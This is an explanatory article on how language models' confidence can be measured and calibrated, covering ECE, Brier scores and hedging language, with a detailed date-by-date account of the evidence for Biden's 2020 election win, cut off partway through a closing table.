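# How language models should calibrate confidence on recent and contested facts, with the 2020 US election result as the main example

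## What does it mean for a language model's confidence to be calibrated?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people now ask them factual questions. Some of these questions have firm answers, while others concern events whose facts are still coming in or claims that some people reject. A model's confidence is the probability it gives, in numbers or in words, that its answer is correct. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is correct at each level of confidence.

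The 2020 US presidential election is a good test case because the right level of confidence in an answer to "Who won?" depended so much on when somebody asked. On the morning of 3 November, nobody could know the winner. States were still counting votes for several days afterwards. Counts, audits and court rulings then established that Joe Biden had beaten Donald Trump. Trump and many of his supporters still reject the result.

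### Where a model's facts come from

During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers so that the next token (a word or part of a word) becomes more probable given what came before. Faced with a question, the trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. For an answer of three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, that gives:

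$$P(abc \mid \text{question}) = P(a \mid \text{question}) \times P(b \mid \text{question}, a) \times P(c \mid \text{question}, a, b)$$

A language model answers a question by predicting likely tokens, not by looking up a record. If its training text contained many sentences naming Biden as the winner in 2020, it gives the tokens for "Biden" a high probability when asked who won. If the text contained almost nothing about a later election, the model still produces an answer from general patterns about candidates and elections, and that answer is just as fluent.

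A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data holds no information, but even its developer may give more than one date for it. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data for Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of February 2025 for the same model, the date through which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The effective cutoff, the date up to which a model knows a given subject, can differ from both.

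A model can also get facts from outside its training. A search tool fetches web pages and adds their text to the model's input alongside the question. A chatbot's operator can add facts by hand. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models for some weeks to comply with US export controls, and it added a notice about this to the standing instructions that Claude receives before each conversation. The notice states that the events came after Claude's training cutoff and that Claude has no other source for them, and it instructs Claude to check for newer information whenever it can search.

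A model's decision to search depends on how confident it is in what it already knows. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors in this decision. An overconfident model answers from memory when it needs current information, while an underconfident one spends time and money searching for things it could have answered directly.

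### The definition and two scores

Take all the answers a model gives with confidence *p*. The model is calibrated if a share *p* of them are correct, and if this holds for every value of *p*. Hu and colleagues write the condition as

$$\Pr(C = 1 \mid S = t) = t \quad \text{for all } t \in [0,1]$$

where *S* is the confidence score and *C* equals 1 when the answer is correct. Calibration is a property of a body of answers, and it is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated and wrong three times in ten. Overconfidence means stating more confidence than the rate of correct answers supports.

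The most common measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. Of the first group, 48 (80%) are right, and of the second, 26 (65%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 points and 5 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Overconfidence in one bin does not cancel underconfidence in another, because the formula takes the absolute value of each bin's gap. Within a single bin they do cancel, so a low ECE can hide miscalibration.

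The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. A correct answer given at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. Ten answers at 90%, nine of them right, therefore score (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09. A model that says 50% every time scores 0.25, however many of its answers are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models this way, and the best reached 0.103.

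The Brier score has a property that ECE lacks: on average, nobody can improve it by shading the truth. If an answer has probability *q* of being right and the model states *p*, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The right-hand side is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If a claim has a 60% chance of being right, stating 90% confidence gives an average penalty of 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33, while stating 60% gives 0.24. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

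### Calibrated and uninformative

A forecaster can be calibrated while ignoring all the evidence. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives the example of a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every evening in a place where it rains on half the days. This forecaster is calibrated, and so is a rival with a crystal ball who announces 0% or 100% and is always right. Both score perfectly on calibration, but only the rival's forecasts help someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

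Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated the same comparison for question answering, with 100,000 questions of varying difficulty and ten answers to each. A method that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 got an ECE of 0.00, the same as a method with access to the right answers. Their Brier scores differed, at 0.25 for the constant method and 0.00 for the other. They also differed on a ranking measure, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The constant method scored 0.50, the level expected by chance, and the method with access to the right answers scored 1.00.

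In the identity above, the first term, (*p* − *q*)², measures miscalibration. The second, *q*(1 − *q*), shrinks only when the model separates answers that are nearly always right from those that are nearly always wrong. A chatbot that is right three quarters of the time and gives every answer 75% confidence has a first term of zero across the whole set. But it would give the same 75% to Biden's victory in 2020 and to its guess about last night's council election, so its confidence wouldn't help the user tell which answer is more reliable.

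### How an average hides the recent questions

Now take 1,000 answers, all given at 90% confidence. Most concern old facts, and a minority concern recent events.

| Questions | Answers | Stated confidence | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old facts | 900 | 90% | 855 | 95% |
| Recent events | 100 | 90% | 45 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 90% |

If a model states 90% confidence in every answer and is right on 95% of 900 old facts and 45% of 100 recent ones, all its answers fall into the same bin, whose accuracy is 90%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore zero, and the model is perfectly calibrated overall, yet it is wrong more often than right on recent events. Its 5-point underconfidence on the 900 old facts exactly offsets its 45-point overconfidence on the 100 recent ones. Measuring the two groups separately gives an average gap of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 ×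 0.45 = 0.09.

The Brier score partly reveals this problem. The model scores 0.09, while one that gave the same answers but stated 95% confidence on old facts and 45% on recent events would score 0.0675. Nine tenths of that improvement comes from the recent questions, although they are one tenth of the total. But an evaluator who sees only the 0.09 cannot tell which questions account for the loss, and someone who uses the chatbot mainly to follow the news is relying on a model that is right about recent events only 45% of the time.

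*Multicalibration* is a stricter requirement that the model be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, even where groups overlap. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) illustrates the need for it with a model that is underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about citations in functional analysis, a branch of mathematics. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses medical questions as its example group, because a patient needs the confidence scores to be right for those questions in particular.

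Some rule must limit which groups of questions count, since any forecaster looks bad on the questions it got wrong. Under Dawid's rule, the evaluator may select a group using only information the forecaster had when making the forecast. Recent events qualify because a question about last week's vote usually includes the date, and the developer knows roughly when the training data ends. So it is fair to expect a model to be calibrated on recent events as a separate class, and a good overall score is no evidence that it is.

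### Why one election proves nothing

Calibration compares a stated probability with the share of answers that turn out to be correct. With a single event, that share can only be 0% or 100%, so one election can't show whether an 89% forecast was calibrated. On the eve of the 2020 election, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Biden an 89% chance, and he won. Forecasters who gave him 60% or 99% would also have picked the winner, and the 99% forecast would have had the best Brier score of the three. A Trump win wouldn't have proved the 89% forecast wrong either, because things with an 11% chance happen about one time in nine.

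No one can rerun the election, either. When FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance of winning in 2016, the number was the share of a statistical model's simulated elections that she won. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) calls the idea of repeating the real election many times "a fantasy".

Waiting for more presidential elections does not help much. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how long it would take to identify an ideal forecaster, one whose 89% forecasts come true 89% of the time. This forecaster would need seven elections, or 28 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone flipping a coin, and 2,588 years to have the same chance against a rival with 85% skill.

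The fifty states look like a way out, since each has its own result. They are not fifty separate tests, however, because a polling error in one state tends to turn up in its neighbours. With *N* states, *T* elections, a variance of σ² for each forecasting success or failure and a correlation of ρ between states, Grimmer and colleagues give the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy as

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{N T} + \frac{\sigma^2 \rho}{T}$$

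Adding states shrinks only the first term. If the correlation were 0.5, fifty states in one election would carry about as much information as two independent contests. The same caution applies to *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (2021), which scored daily forecasts for 13 battleground states in 2020. The statistical model looked well calibrated across more than 2,800 forecasts, but these were 216 days of forecasts for each of only 13 outcomes.

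The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked on *The Economist*'s forecasts, thinks this case is overstated. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), he argues that forecasters predict vote margins as well as winners, and that margins expose a bad forecaster much sooner. He agrees, though, that there will never be enough data to choose between two reasonable forecasts. His objection is a good one for forecasters, but it helps less with a chatbot asked who won, because that answer is either right or wrong.

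Calibration is much easier to measure for language models than for election forecasters, because an evaluator can ask a model thousands of questions. A test can cover several hundred elections in many countries, with each question set a few days after the vote and only the news reports available by then. If errors are independent, the standard error of the measured share of correct answers is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For answers at 90% confidence, that is 3 points with 100 questions and 1 point with 900, so 100 questions would be enough to detect a 45-point gap like the one in the table. Errors with a common cause, such as a training cutoff before all of the elections, would make the real uncertainty larger, as shared errors across states do in an election forecast.

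Someone still has to choose the class of questions used to measure calibration. A question about the 2020 election result belongs with questions about US presidential elections, close elections, elections whose loser refused to concede and, at the time, that week's news. A model might be calibrated on some of these classes and not on others. Dawid treats the choice of class as an unsolved problem and concludes that a single case has no definitive probability. Calling one answer about 2020 well calibrated is therefore shorthand for saying that the model's way of arriving at confidence is well calibrated across questions of that kind.

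### Three reasons to be unsure

Two answers can deserve the same confidence for different reasons. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, distinguish what we can't know, mostly because it lies in the future, from what we don't know but could in principle establish. Their example is a coin that somebody flips and immediately covers with a hand. The chance of heads is one half both before the flip and while the coin is covered, but once the coin has landed, a person can lift the hand and look.

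Before the polls closed in 2020, the election was undecided, so no search could have found the winner. The useful reply was a forecast, labelled as one, with a probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend that models abstain when uncertainty is irreducible. That makes sense for the case they mainly have in mind, a question so ambiguous that it has several valid answers. It seems too strict for an election, since "Biden is the favourite, with about a 90% chance of winning" is a good answer to somebody asking on the eve of the vote.

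Once voting had ended in the 2020 US election, the ballots had settled the result, but nobody knew it yet. A claim in this state, where the decisive evidence does not yet exist or nobody has published it, is a developing claim. A model may also not know a result that others know, because it came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model should then search for more evidence or, if it can't, tell the user how recent its information is. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, determines how far its confidence should move after a search. OpenAI's published rules for its models, as *SpecEval* (2025) quotes them, also list outdated information and predictions of the future as separate causes of uncertainty, and they suggest wording such as "If my information is up to date".

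A disputed claim is one that some people or institutions reject, and the dispute alone does not show that the evidence is weak. When specialists read the same incomplete data differently, their disagreement is a sign that the question is open, and the model should be less confident. When the decisive evidence is in and has survived independent checks, the claim is settled, even if a losing candidate denies it. The model should then state the result with the confidence the evidence supports and report the dispute as a fact about what people believe. It should not lower its probability that Biden won the 2020 election just because millions of people reject the result.

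There is some evidence that models represent different kinds of uncertainty differently. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity on pairs of prompts built to create one kind of uncertainty without naming it. When they translated the differences into vocabulary, conflicting evidence corresponded to words like "controversial" and "contentious", and missing information to "cannot" and "unable". *U-Space* presents this as a preliminary probe. However, *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found that, in their answers, models tend to blame an ambiguous question and seldom admit that they lack the ability to answer it.

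### Probabilities, percentages and words

A model conveys confidence in three ways, which may not agree. The first is through token probabilities, which are always present. Researchers often score an answer by taking the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers don't score lower just because they are long. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses this method. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.6. But these scores apply to particular strings of text, and several strings can express the same answer. If a model assigns 0.5 to "Biden", 0.3 to "Joe Biden" and 0.15 to "Joseph R. Biden", its probability for the man is 0.95, though no single string has a probability above 0.5. Braun and colleagues make the general point that the probability of a sequence is not the same as the reliability of the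 answer.

Stated percentages avoid this problem because the model writes "I am 80% sure" after its answer. They work with closed systems whose token probabilities are hidden, but they shift with the phrasing of the request. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can be well calibrated in its token probabilities and poorly calibrated in the percentages it states, or the reverse, so anyone who claims that a model is calibrated has to specify which signal the evaluator tested.

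Most users see ordinary words rather than either kind of number. These include hedges, such as "probably" or "according to early reports", which lower the confidence of a statement. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) grouped answers from two models, Qwen and Llama, by their wording and checked how often the part given from the model's own knowledge was right.

| Wording | Qwen: answers | Qwen: correct | Llama: answers | Llama: correct |
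|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| No hedge word | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

Both models were right more often when they used more confident words, so the words are informative. But their accuracy didn't match what the words usually mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, while Qwen's answers in that row were right less than half the time. The last row is probably the most important for everyday use. Qwen attached no confidence word to about two thirds of its answers. Readers would naturally take these answers as certain, but about four in ten were wrong.

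## How certain was the 2020 US election result at each date?

People who say that Biden won in 2020 usually mean that he got more votes than Trump in the deciding states, that he became the lawful president-elect, and that fraud did not change the result. The evidence for these three claims arrived at different times. By 7 November 2020, vote counts had made Biden's lead in the deciding states nearly certain. The legal result was not final until 7 January 2021, when Congress finished counting the electors' votes. The fraud question took longest because courts, auditors and investigators had to examine specific allegations, and some of them were still doing so in 2022.

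Americans choose a president state by state. Each state has a number of electors, and all but two states give all of theirs to the candidate with the most votes there. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electors to win. Trump disputed the results in six states that Biden carried: Pennsylvania (20 electors), Georgia (16), Michigan (16), Arizona (11), Wisconsin (10) and Nevada (6). Biden finished with 306 electors, so he would have had to lose at least 37 to fall short of a majority. No two of the six states have that many combined. Anyone who claims that fraud decided the election therefore has to show it in at least three states.

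### Election night

On the night of 3 November, nobody had enough information to name a winner. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that has counted the votes in every presidential election since 1848, did not declare one because neither candidate had secured 270 electors (Slodysko, 2020, *EXPLAINING RACE CALLS*). Trump claimed victory anyway, saying, "Frankly, we did win this election."

Trump's lead in Pennsylvania was weaker evidence that he would win the state than it looked. Early on Wednesday he was ahead by 675,000 votes, but more than 1.5 million remained to be counted, according to the Associated Press' *Why AP hasn't called Pennsylvania* (2020), and most of those had been cast by mail. State law barred officials from processing mail ballots before Election Day, so these were counted late. They also leaned heavily towards Biden, probably because Trump had spent months claiming,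 without proof, that voting by mail would lead to widespread fraud. By Thursday morning his lead had fallen to about 136,000, according to PBS News' *Why the AP has not declared a winner in Pennsylvania*.

The early lead was misleading because a partial count is not a random sample. If counties had counted ballots in random order, a lead of 675,000 after roughly five million votes would have settled the state's result. But the order depends on state law and on how people voted. WHYY's *AP has declared winners in elections for nearly 180 years* explains that an early Republican lead may shrink if officials count in-person votes first, but could point to a comfortable win if they count mail ballots first. To interpret a lead, an observer has to know which ballots remain as well as how many.

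On election night, a careful observer could have said that Trump led Pennsylvania's count, that the remaining ballots probably favoured Biden, and that either man could still win the state.

### The Pennsylvania arithmetic

Suppose a candidate trails by *L* votes with *N* ballots left and wins a share *s* of them. Counting two candidates only, the trailing candidate gains *sN* votes and the leader gains (1 − *s*)*N*, so the gap closes by (2*s* − 1)*N*. To overtake the leader, the candidate needs

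$$(2s-1)N > L, \quad \text{or} \quad s > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{L}{2N}$$

Early on 4 November, *L* was 675,000 and *N* was at least 1.5 million. Biden therefore needed 0.5 + 675,000/3,000,000, or 72.5% of the remaining vote, and slightly less if *N* was larger. That is a very high share in a closely divided state. But when the Associated Press (2020) called the race there, it reported that its analysis put his share of the mail vote between Wednesday and Friday at roughly 75%. Winning 75% of 1.5 million ballots would have gained him 750,000 votes on Trump and left him 75,000 ahead. His final margin was 80,555. The close match is partly luck, since 1.5 million was a rounded minimum and some of the remaining ballots weren't mail ballots.

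Biden had taken the lead in Pennsylvania by early Friday, 6 November. He was ahead by about 6,000 votes, with tens of thousands still to be counted (Slodysko, 2020, *Why AP hasn't called Pennsylvania*). If 100,000 ballots remained, Trump needed only 53% of them to catch up. At 11:15 that night, Biden led by 28,800 votes, with about 89,000 mail ballots left (CKPG Today, 2020, *Why AP hasn't called Pennsylvania*). Trump now needed 66.2% of those ballots, but he had been winning only about a quarter of the mail vote.

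The AP still waited because Biden's margin was 0.43%, and Pennsylvania law requires a recount below 0.5%. By late Saturday morning he led by 34,243 votes, or 0.51%, with roughly 62,000 mail ballots left. The share of those ballots Trump needed to catch up had risen to 77.6%. At about 11:25 a.m. on 7 November, the AP declared that Biden had won Pennsylvania and the presidency. That night, WITF's *Even with election called for Joe Biden* (2020) put the lead at nearly 37,000, with nearly 61,000 mailed ballots still to process. Trump would have needed about 80% of those ballots to catch up, even though they outnumbered Biden's lead.

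This calculation depends on an accurate *N*. The 62,000 included only mail ballots, but states also have provisional ballots, which voters cast when officials still need to check their eligibility. If 100,000 provisional ballots had also remained, Trump would have needed a smaller share of all remaining ballots, 60.6%. If he had kept winning a quarter of the mail ballots, he would have needed about 83% of the provisional ones.

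### What the AP means by a race call

Before calling a race, the Associated Press (AP) asks whether the trailing candidates can still catch the leader, and it makes the call only when the answer is an unquestionable "no" (*How the AP calls election winners*, 2024). Its analysts study the vote by county and, where they can, by type of ballot, along with estimates of the uncounted vote and a large survey of voters called VoteCast. They never call a race before the polls close, and they do not treat a concession as proof. For the closest major contests, every member of the decision team has to agree (Meir, *How does AP call races?*, 2024).

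The agency also has two terms for races it has not called. A race is "too early to call" while officials still have regular ballots to count, whatever the margin. It is "too close to call" when only provisional and late-arriving absentee ballots remain and the winner is still unclear. Pennsylvania was too early to call during the week of the election. The distinction is useful to anyone describing a developing claim, because "too early" means that ordinary counting will probably settle the race.

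The AP sometimes calls a race even when a recount is possible. Since 2000, states have held more than 30 recounts in statewide races, and only three changed the winner, each in a contest decided by hundreds of votes. The AP called Wisconsin for Biden although his lead was under one percentage point, because a recount was unlikely to reverse a margin of more than 20,000 votes. A recount of the state's two most populous counties later added 87 votes to his lead.

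The AP puts its accuracy in recent general elections above 99.9%. In the 2024 primaries, it made two wrong calls in more than 2,500 races, both in state legislative races. This excellent record includes many easy calls. The AP declared winners in more than 5,000 contests in 2020, and many were never close. Its accuracy may be lower in the closest races, just as a language model with a good overall calibration score may be less well calibrated on the hardest questions.

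By the afternoon of 7 November, a careful observer could say that Biden had won enough electoral votes to become president. Even newsrooms that had not yet called Arizona, Georgia or Nevada projected 273 electors for him. The observer should have added that the result was unofficial, because none of the disputed states had certified its count. It was still a forecast, though a strong one, that Biden would take office, and investigators had had little time to examine claims of fraud.

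### Arizona, called early and called correctly

Fox News called Arizona for Biden just before midnight Eastern time on election night, when he led there by 9 points. The AP followed at 2:50 a.m., with the lead at 5 points. NBC, ABC, CBS and CNN did not call the state until 12 November (NPR, *AP Explains Calling Arizona For Biden Early, Before It Got Very Close*, 2020). By then Biden's lead was just over 10,000 votes.

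Lethbridge News Now's *Why AP called Arizona for Biden* (2020) gives the AP's reasoning at the time of its call. Biden led by roughly 130,000 votes with about 2.6 million counted, or 80% of the expected total. Those figures imply that 650,000 ballots were left, and Trump needed 60% of them to catch up. Turnout was actually higher, at about 3.4 million, so closer to 800,000 ballots were left and he needed only 58.1%.

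Biden's lead in Arizona had fallen to about 68,000 votes by Thursday, with some 450,000 left to count, according to WBUR's *Why AP Called Arizona For Biden* (2020). His final margin was 10,457. Assuming 800,000 votes were left when AP called the state, Trump won about 57.5% of the two-candidate vote counted after that, less than one percentage point short of the share he needed to win the state.

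Arizona had reported about two thirds of its total vote shortly after 10:30 p.m. Eastern time, and the later ballots were better for Trump, the opposite of the shift in Pennsylvania. Sally Buzbee, then the AP's executive editor, told NPR that the call was based at least partly on past voting patterns. In recent elections, Arizona's late ballots had trended more Democratic than they did in 2020. The pandemic had also changed who voted early and how, and the share of Americans voting in advance rose from 42% to 70%.

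The AP stands by its decision. David Scott, its political editor at the time, said he would make the same call again. Buzbee said her team analysed each day's returns and never expected Trump to gain enough to win the state. But she also said it is normal to "sweat it out a little bit" after a call, and that the AP would have withdrawn this one if the lead had flipped. Those remarks are hard to reconcile with an unquestionable "no".

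The AP had a much wider safety margin when it called Arizona in 2024 than in 2020. It made the 2024 call on the Saturday night after the election. MPR News' *Why AP called Arizona for Trump* (2024) reports that Trump then led Kamala Harris by about 185,000 votes, with roughly 443,000 ballots left to count. Harris needed 71% of those ballots to catch up.

The AP's 2:50 a.m. call in Arizona is better judged by the evidence available then than by Biden's eventual win, since a single election can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Trump could plausibly have won 60% of the remaining ballots, and one reason to expect him to win less was a pattern from elections before the pandemic. In the author's judgement, the evidence supported about 85 to 90% confidence, but the AP announced the result as a certainty. Four of the six experienced news organisations looking at the same count waited eight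 more days to call the state. Their caution was also evidence, and a model that reads only the first call will be overconfident.

### Georgia's hand count and the certified results

Georgia's risk-limiting audit was the first large independent check on the machines. In this kind of audit, auditors compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result and enlarge the sample until they have strong evidence for the winner. Closer races need larger samples. VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020), by the election-technology organisation that assisted the state, explains that the 0.3% margin required a count of every ballot. Between 11 and 19 November, teams in all 159 counties sorted and counted just over five million ballots by hand.

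The hand count gave Biden 2,475,141 votes and Trump 2,462,857, a margin of 12,284. NTD's *Trump campaign disputes Georgia hand count audit reaffirming Biden lead* notes that this was 496 votes less than Biden's lead before the audit. The Georgia Secretary of State's *2020 General Election Risk Limiting Audit* describes the difference as well within normal human error, and cites research that found error rates of up to 2% in hand counts. Since 2% of five million is 100,000 ballots, far more than the margin, the small net change is better evidence for the result than the error rate is. If the machines had moved enough votes from Trump to Biden to change the result, the hand count of paper ballots would have shifted the margin by many thousands of votes instead of 496. The Carter Center (2021), which observed the audit, commended the process and concluded that it should increase confidence in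 the state's elections.

The Trump campaign correctly objected that Georgia's hand count did not include matching voters' signatures. Election workers check the signatures on mail ballot envelopes, then separate the envelopes from the ballots to keep the vote secret. Counting the ballots again can show that the machines read them correctly, but not that everyone who sent one was eligible. After 19 November it was reasonable to be almost sure that the state's ballots favoured Biden, but allegations about ineligible voters still needed other evidence.

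Election authorities officially declare a count final by certifying it. Georgia certified its result on 20 November, Michigan on 23 November, Pennsylvania and Nevada on 24 November, and Arizona and Wisconsin on 30 November. A later machine recount in Georgia again found Biden ahead, with a final margin of 11,779 votes. Once all six states had certified, an observer could drop the word "unofficial" and say that election authorities had declared Biden the winner in states with more than enough electors. Lawsuits could in principle still have changed a certified result.

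### Fraud allegations before the Justice Department and the courts

On 1 December, Attorney General William Barr told the AP that the Justice Department had so far "not seen fraud on a scale" that could have changed the outcome. *Barr says Justice Department found no evidence of fraud* (Balsamo, 2020) reports that federal prosecutors and FBI agents had followed up specific complaints. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security had also looked into the claim that voting machines had been programmed to skew the results, and found nothing to support it.

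Barr's statement was stronger evidence because he was a close ally of Trump and had warned before the election that mail voting was open to fraud. The Trump campaign replied that the department had not interviewed its witnesses, audited any voting machines or used its subpoena powers. Barr thought a full audit was a job for state and local officials. He also limited his statement to what had been found "to date", so an observer on 1 December could report that federal investigators had found no fraud large enough to change the result, but not that they had finished looking.

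The courts examined many of the allegations in more detail. *Lost, Not Stolen* (Danforth, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) reviews all 64 cases that Trump and his supporters brought in the six states. Its eight authors are conservatives, including two former Republican senators and three former federal judges. They found that judges dismissed 20 cases before a hearing on the merits, plaintiffs withdrew 14, and the other 30 had one. Trump's side won one case, in Pennsylvania, which involved far too few votes to affect the result.

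Judges reached the merits in 30 of the cases. In Arizona, for example, a judge held a trial over signatures on mail ballots and found no evidence of misconduct, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. The common objection that judges threw the cases out on technicalities and never looked at the evidence has some force only for the 20 early dismissals, which are weak evidence about whether the allegations were true. It also doesn't explain why plaintiffs dropped another 14 cases themselves. In Pennsylvania, Trump called the election fraudulent in public, but Danforth and colleagues found that his lawyers never alleged fraud in court.

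In the best-known case, Texas asked the US Supreme Court to let it sue Pennsylvania, Georgia, Michigan and Wisconsin to invalidate their results. Seventeen states and 126 Republican lawmakers supported the request, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court rejects Texas bid to invalidate election results in four states* (2020). On 11 December, in *Texas v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Court refused because Texas lacked standing, meaning it had no legally recognised interest in how other states run their elections. Justices Alito and Thomas would have let Texas file its complaint but granted no other relief.

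The Court rejected the lawsuit without examining the fraud allegations, so it is wrong to say that it found them false. The order ended the most ambitious legal attempt to overturn the election, so it should have made an observer more confident that Biden would take office, but it should have barely changed their estimate of how much fraud had occurred.

### The electors and Congress

The electors voted in their states on 14 December and gave Biden 306 votes to Trump's 232, enough for Biden to win. In seven states, groups of Trump supporters signed rival certificates, but no state government had certified them as electors. Under the law at the time, Congress could reject a state's votes only if both houses agreed, and Democrats controlled the House of Representatives. From 14 December, an observer therefore had very good reason to expect Congress to accept Biden's electoral votes.

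Congress met to count the electoral votes on 6 January 2021. Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol that afternoon and stopped the count for several hours. Members returned in the evening and rejected objections to the electors from Arizona and Pennsylvania. The Arizona objection failed by 303 votes to 121 in the House and 93 to 6 in the Senate. Vice President Mike Pence announced Biden's victory at about 3:40 a.m. on 7 January, which made Biden's election legally final. The count produced no new evidence about the ballots or about fraud, so doubts on those grounds had to be answered with other evidence.

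### Later checks for fraud

The Republican majority in Arizona's Senate hired the firm Cyber Ninjas to review the election in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. The firm reported hand-counting all 2.1 million ballots. Its *Maricopa County Forensic Election Audit* (2021) gives Biden 99 more votes than the official count and Trump 261 fewer, which would widen Biden's margin by 360. Karen Fann, the Republican president of the state Senate, accepted that the two counts were close and said "Truth is truth, numbers are numbers," as Good Morning America reported.

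The Cyber Ninjas review also listed 27,807 ballots from people who appeared to have moved before the election, more than twice Biden's margin in the state. But the firm had compared voter records with a commercial address database, and it acknowledged that some of these people could have voted legally. County officials examined the firm's findings and identified fewer than 100 potentially questionable ballots out of 2.1 million. Danforth and colleagues reviewed both reports and sided with the county.

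The extra 360 votes for Biden also deserve little trust. Election Law Blog published the conclusion of three election analysts who studied the firm's records and found that nobody could validate or replicate its count. It would be inconsistent to dismiss the firm's methods when they cast doubt on the result and then cite its tally as proof that Biden won. The review is still some evidence that he won, because people with a strong motive to find a different winner had access to the ballots for months and did not report one.

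In December 2021, the Associated Press (AP) published a broader check, *AP review finds far too little vote fraud to tip 2020 election* (Cassidy, 2021). Reporters contacted about 340 election offices and asked for every potential case of fraud that officials had identified. They found fewer than 475 in the six disputed states, where voters had cast 25.5 million ballots for president. The AP also published the figures for each state.

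| State | Biden's margin | Potential fraud cases | Cases as a share of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 10,457 | 198 | 1.9% |
| Georgia | 11,779 | 64 | 0.54% |
| Michigan | 154,188 | 56 | 0.04% |
| Nevada | 33,596 | 93–98 | 0.3% |
| Pennsylvania | 80,555 | 26 | 0.03% |
| Wisconsin | 20,682 | 31 | 0.15% |
| All six | 311,257 | fewer than 475 | 0.15% |

Most of these cases could not have helped Biden. Officials stopped many of the ballots before counting them, and nearly all of Michigan's cases were fraudulent ballot requests that never led to an improper vote. One Pennsylvania man pleaded guilty to voting for Trump in his dead mother's name.

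The AP could have missed fraud because some offices did not answer, including those in 11 of Georgia's counties, and its count covers only cases that officials noticed. But erasing Biden's margin would have required about 53 illegal Biden votes for every potential case the AP counted in Arizona, 184 in Georgia and 667 in Wisconsin. Even reversing all three states would only have produced a 269–269 tie in the Electoral College.

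Other reviews reached the same conclusion. Danforth and colleagues list a Michigan Senate investigation under a Republican chairman, inquiries by Nevada's Republican secretary of state, a statewide audit in Pennsylvania, and reviews in Wisconsin by the state's audit bureau and a conservative legal group. They also give an ordinary explanation for Trump's defeat. In Arizona, nearly 60,000 people voted for other Republicans but not for him, and 39,000 of them voted for Biden. Federal investigators began examining the 2020 election again in 2026, but anyone trying to overturn its result with new evidence would have to explain away the paper ballots, the court records and these reviews in several states.

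### Warranted confidence, date by date

The percentages below are the author's judgement, since none of the sources gives a probability for these claims. Reasonable people could disagree with the early estimates by ten points or more, but there is much less room to disagree by 2022.

| Date | Claim | Available evidence | Warranted confidence (author's judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night of 3–4 November 2020 | Biden will win the election | Partial counts; Trump ahead in Pennsylvania with more than 1.5 million votes left, mostly by mail | 55–75% |
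| 4 November, 2:50 a.m. | Biden has carried Arizona | Lead of about 130,000 with 80% of the expected vote counted; calls by Fox News and the AP only | 85–90% |
| 7 November | Biden got more votes in enough states to win | Pennsylvania arithmetic; calls by the AP and the networks | Above 99% |
| 7 November | Biden will become the lawful president-elect | The same counts, with certification and lawsuits still to come | 95–98% |
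| 19 November | Biden got more votes in Georgia | Hand count of about five million ballots | Above 99.5% |
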